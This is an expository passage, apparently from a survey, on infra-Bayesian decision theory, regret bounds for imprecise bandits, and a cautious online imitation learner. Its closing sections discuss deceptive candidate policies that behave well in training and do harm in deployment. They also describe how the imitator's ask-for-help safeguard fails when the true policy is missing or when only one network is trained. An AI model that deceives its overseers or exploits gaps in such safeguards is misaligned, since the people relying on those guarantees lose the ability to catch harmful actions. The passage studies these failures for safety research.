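A worst-case agent can't simply apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in its set. Suppose a fair coin decides between games L and R, and a hidden switch is either on or off. In L, playing wins 3 if the switch is on and loses 1 if it is off. In R the outcomes are reversed. Refusing to play scores 0. Before the coin lands, the plan to play in both games has an expected value of ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 whichever way the switch is set. But once the agent sees L, the worst case for playing is a loss of 1, so it refuses. It also refuses if it sees R, so it always scores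 0.

The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by attaching to each distribution a constant that records the value of the branch that did not occur. After L, playing is worth 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 if the switch is on and −0.5 + 1.5 = 1 if it is off. Refusing is worth −0.5 if the switch is on, so the agent sticks to its plan.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind. It behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent if every hypothesis contains a single distribution. In an environment with the kind of uncertainty described here, it had lower worst-case regret than classical agents. The implementation only handles problems without states, so it doesn't yet show whether the approach works for long episodes.

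### Which guarantees exist, and what they cost

The theory defines regret over T rounds as T times the highest worst-case value of a true hypothesis, minus the reward the learner collects. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy proved a bound of order √T on this regret for one-step problems in which linear equations determine the set of possible outcomes.

Appel and Kosoy extend the decision-estimation coefficient to hypotheses that are sets of distributions. They measure the distance between an estimate and a hypothesis as the distance to the nearest distribution in the set, so a hypothesis that allows more distributions is harder to refute. For a finite class, the total estimation error is at most ln(2|𝓜|/δ), almost the same as for ordinary models. The learner must also avoid estimates that are too optimistic about the reward, which adds regret of order √T. In general, the upper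 and lower bounds are further apart than in the classical theory, but they are close enough to show for which classes regret can be bounded by a power of T with exponent below 1.

Their bound on the regret over T episodes is of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors, for episodes with S states and a restriction on rewards similar to requiring their total to be between 0 and 1. The average regret falls to ε after about H²S³A/ε² episodes, or 20 million for H = S = 10, two actions and ε = 0.1. The bound grows with the number of states, so it is of little use in large environments. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient.

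The benchmark is also weaker than usual, because the learner may do no better than the guaranteed value even when the environment is more favorable than the worst case. Appel and Kosoy cite environments of this type in which regret against the best policy in hindsight is exponential in the horizon, so competing with that policy is not a realistic alternative.

Kosoy and Pathak give the first polynomial-time algorithm with regret of order √T, again for one-step problems with linear equations. Actions and outcomes are vectors, each from a ball. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of the combinations of action and average outcome that it considers possible. In the simpler of two versions, it works as follows:

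1. It picks the action whose worst outcome within the ellipsoid gives the highest reward.
2. It repeats this action for a block of rounds.
3. It enlarges the ellipsoid if the average outcome of the block lies outside.

The number of enlargements grows only logarithmically with the block length. The learner may never discover every possible outcome, but it doesn't need to know about those that never occur. This version has regret of order T^⅔. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the improvement to √T, which comes from ending a block early when the outcomes deviate strongly.

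Small changes, such as having outcomes come from a simplex instead of a ball, make the problem NP-hard. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where finding the best action for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still computationally hard.

### A cautious imitator

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) shows how much a safety guarantee can depend on realizability. It studies an imitator in an environment that never resets, so a single mistake can have permanent consequences. The imitator has a prior over a class of policies that contains the demonstrator's. It updates the prior whenever the demonstrator acts, and keeps the leading candidates, roughly those with posterior weight of at least α.

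The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading candidate gives it, and hands the decision to the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If one candidate plays a and b with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and another plays them with 0.5 each, the imitator plays a with probability 0.5, plays b with probability 0.3, and hands over the decision with probability 0.2.

As long as the demonstrator's policy is among the leading candidates, the imitator never takes an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would. If this policy has prior weight w, the probability that its posterior weight ever falls below α is at most α/w. For w = 10⁻⁶ and α = 10⁻⁸, this bound is 1%. A smaller α lowers the bound but makes the imitator ask for help more often. These requests become rare as it learns, and events unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator.

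This protects even against a deceptive candidate, one that copies the demonstrator perfectly until it can do harm. When it deviates, the true policy is still among the leading candidates and gives the harmful action a low probability, so the imitator asks for help instead. But if the true policy is missing, all the leading candidates might, in some rare situation, give a harmful action a probability of 0.1, although the demonstrator would never take it. Because the candidates agree, the imitator does not ask for help and takes the action one time in ten.

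Critics and defenders disagreed about whether this is the main weakness. One critic was more worried about the gap between Bayesian theory and deep learning. Neural-network training produces a single candidate instead of a full posterior, and a deceptive candidate may be simpler than an honest one and fit the training data equally well. The reply, about a related training scheme, was that realizability in the Bayesian sense already rules this out. If training environments come from the same prior as the real one, no candidate can distinguish training from deployment, so none can behave well in training and misbehave only in deployment. Anyone who still expects deception must therefore believe that the assumption is false. The critic agreed that, under this definition, the difficulty lies in the assumption, but seriously doubted that it could hold in practice.

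Both concerns apply to the imitator. Its guarantee depends on comparing several candidates, so a system that trains only one network loses the guarantee even if the class is realizable. Training many networks and asking for help when they disagree would not restore it if all of them were wrong in the same way. Imitation doesn't require the class to contain an exact model of the world, only the demonstrator's policy, but even that is a lot to assume if the demonstrator is a person.
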